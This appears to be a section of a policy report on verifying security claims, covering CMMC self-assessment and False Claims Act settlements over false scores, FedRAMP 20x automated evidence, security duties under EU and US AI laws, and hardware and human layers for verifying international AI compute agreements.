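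Vought's memorandum also takes a small step towards better evidence. An agency that asks a cloud company for a bill of materials should ask for one that covers the live system. A list derived from a test environment won't be enough, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog from the law firm Covington. The company still writes the list, but a verifier could compare the hashes in it with an attestation from the running server.

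The change may be slow to reach vendors. In *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the law firm Wiley expected many agencies to keep using the form in the short term. It also noted that a separate procurement rule on software security, still in preparation, could force agencies to revise their policies again.

### Defence contractors

For years, the US Defense Department let contractors score their own security. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside assessments for contractors that handle more sensitive information.

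| CMMC level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled but unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Similar information on the most sensitive programmes | 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

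At every level, a senior official at the contractor must also affirm each year that the company still complies, which is a self-attestation. The department began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025, mostly with self-assessments, and scheduled wider use of outside assessors for November 2026. It estimated that nearly two-thirds of its contractors would need only Level 1, so most will continue to assess themselves.

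Two False Claims Act settlements show why the department wanted outsiders to check the scores. The scoring system starts at 110 and deducts one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so a score can be negative. According to the Justice Department, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It had also let another company host its email without ensuring that the host met federal security requirements. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

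The original score of 104 could have been an honest mistake, but leaving the false score in the government's records for almost a year after July 2022 could not have been. An outside assessment in 2021 would probably have prevented this.

In September 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 in a settlement with the government. The government alleged that a laboratory doing military research had failed to run antivirus software, and that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a fictitious computing environment instead of the laboratory's real one. The settlement didn't determine whether the allegations were true.

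Nothing tied that score of 98 to a particular computer, so a contractor could have reported it for a system that didn't exist. Signed measurements from the laboratory's computers could have shown whether those computers had loaded the antivirus software.

In both cases, insiders brought the original lawsuits. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and that incentive may do more to expose false scores than occasional government inspections.

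### Automated evidence for cloud services

Federal agencies buy cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses a service once so that many agencies can use it. Teuscher (2025), who took part in the program's 2025 pilot, describes the older process in *Automating the RMF* as manual and based on static documents, and so unable to keep up with constantly changing software.

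The new process, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of this documentation with Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes that a company has to demonstrate. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that engineers change a system by redeploying version-controlled files wherever reasonable, instead of editing the live system. A program can check this by comparing the live settings with the approved files.

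AWS reports that in the second phase of the pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, and companies had to address the rest in other ways. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires companies to repeat the checks on non-machine items, such as written procedures, at least every three months. An independent assessor, or in some cases FedRAMP itself, then assesses how the company does all this, and the company must submit the results unaltered.

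FedRAMP granted the first authorisations in this phase on 6 March 2026. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reported in June that the rules were final. In November, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at Class C, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). Class C roughly corresponds to the old "moderate" level.

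Automated checks are good at catching mistakes. Suppose an engineer accidentally turns off encryption on a database. An annual audit would find the error after six months on average, while a daily automated check would find it within a day.

The checks are weaker against lies, because the company usually runs them itself. It could point the program at a clean copy of the database, or edit the result from "off" to "on". As a safeguard, a preview of FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires assessors to evaluate the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of the automated checks. A company could strengthen the checks by running the program in a TEE and signing its output, but the program would still need a reliable way to find every database.

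In its review of the pilot, FedRAMP (2026) praised companies' freedom to demonstrate security in their own way, saying it freed them from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". It also found that consistent machine-readable submissions were quicker to review. These aims conflict, because the more freedom companies have, the harder it is for an agency to compare their evidence.

### Security claims under AI laws

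AI laws rely mainly on what developers write about themselves, though regulators have different powers to question it.

| Rule | What the developer has to do about security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
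| EU code of practice for these models (voluntary) | Set a security goal, describe measures against theft of the weights and report to the AI Office | The developer, with outside reviewers in some cases, and then the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights | No routine inspector, but the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

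California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the four requires cryptographic evidence. The EU code comes closest, because it lists attested TEEs among the ways to protect unreleased weights where appropriate. But the TEEs are meant to prevent theft, and the developer doesn't have to send the attestations to the AI Office. The office could ask for them when it investigates a company, because it has broad powers to request information.

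SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to make a materially false statement about whether it follows its own framework. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it targets lies more than mistakes. The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If such a company saw a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for one false statement would be at most $100,000, far less than good protection for model weights costs, though the company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation.

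The EU's fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer supplies that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures for computing power, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A developer that reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ calculations instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵ could therefore avoid the security duty, unless the Commission looked into the model for some other reason.

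The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once these rules apply, most providers will assess their own systems, including their cybersecurity, and sign a declaration that they comply.

### Agreements between rival states

A regulator can fine or subpoena a company in its own country, but not a foreign government. If the US and China agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would suspect the other of cheating, and neither would accept a signed form as proof of compliance. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now can affect which agreements are politically possible later.

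*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors have to confirm that a state has described its declared work accurately and that this work follows the rules. They also have to confirm that the state isn't doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Attestation helps only with checking declared work.

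Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. Each layer could in principle detect violations by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
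| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total computation, and trusted chips check the declared work, for example by repeating parts of it | Inspectors need their own secure computers, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
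| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to do so | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If the layers were independent, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But the success of whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying depends partly on whether the same people keep a secret. If those three always failed together, the chance would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

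Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, so an agreement signed soon would rest mostly on them. In the example, if all three failed together, they would miss half of all violations.

The state under inspection would own the chips and could tamper with them, so Ansari thinks verification hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment is, rather than to make it impossible.

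Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how soon states could use them, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include chips that count their own calculations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits. Some cruder methods of monitoring already work:

- **Cloud companies' records** show who rented which chips and for how long, but they don't cover a company's own data centres.
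- **Power monitoring** can find a large computing site, but can't tell AI training from a climate simulation.
- **Workload classifiers** use signals such as power and network traffic to recognise AI training, with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests. Nobody has systematically tested them against a developer that tries to disguise its work.

Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the classifier classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Inspectors would need another way to investigate the alarms.

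Measuring most of the computation may not be enough either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how to stop a state from secretly training models on chips it says are only answering users' requests. Its author wants at least one of three safeguards: accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or rechecking outputs so closely that almost no hidden data could leave with them. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an unaccounted-for 5% would be 5,000 chips, enough for a project of the size Baker and colleagues want to regulate.

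In May 2026, more than 100 researchers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In a discussion of *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, one participant suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

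Chips that count their own calculations will take longer. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If they had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Few companies make advanced chips now, but more may start in the meantime, and states would have to persuade each new one to include the counters.
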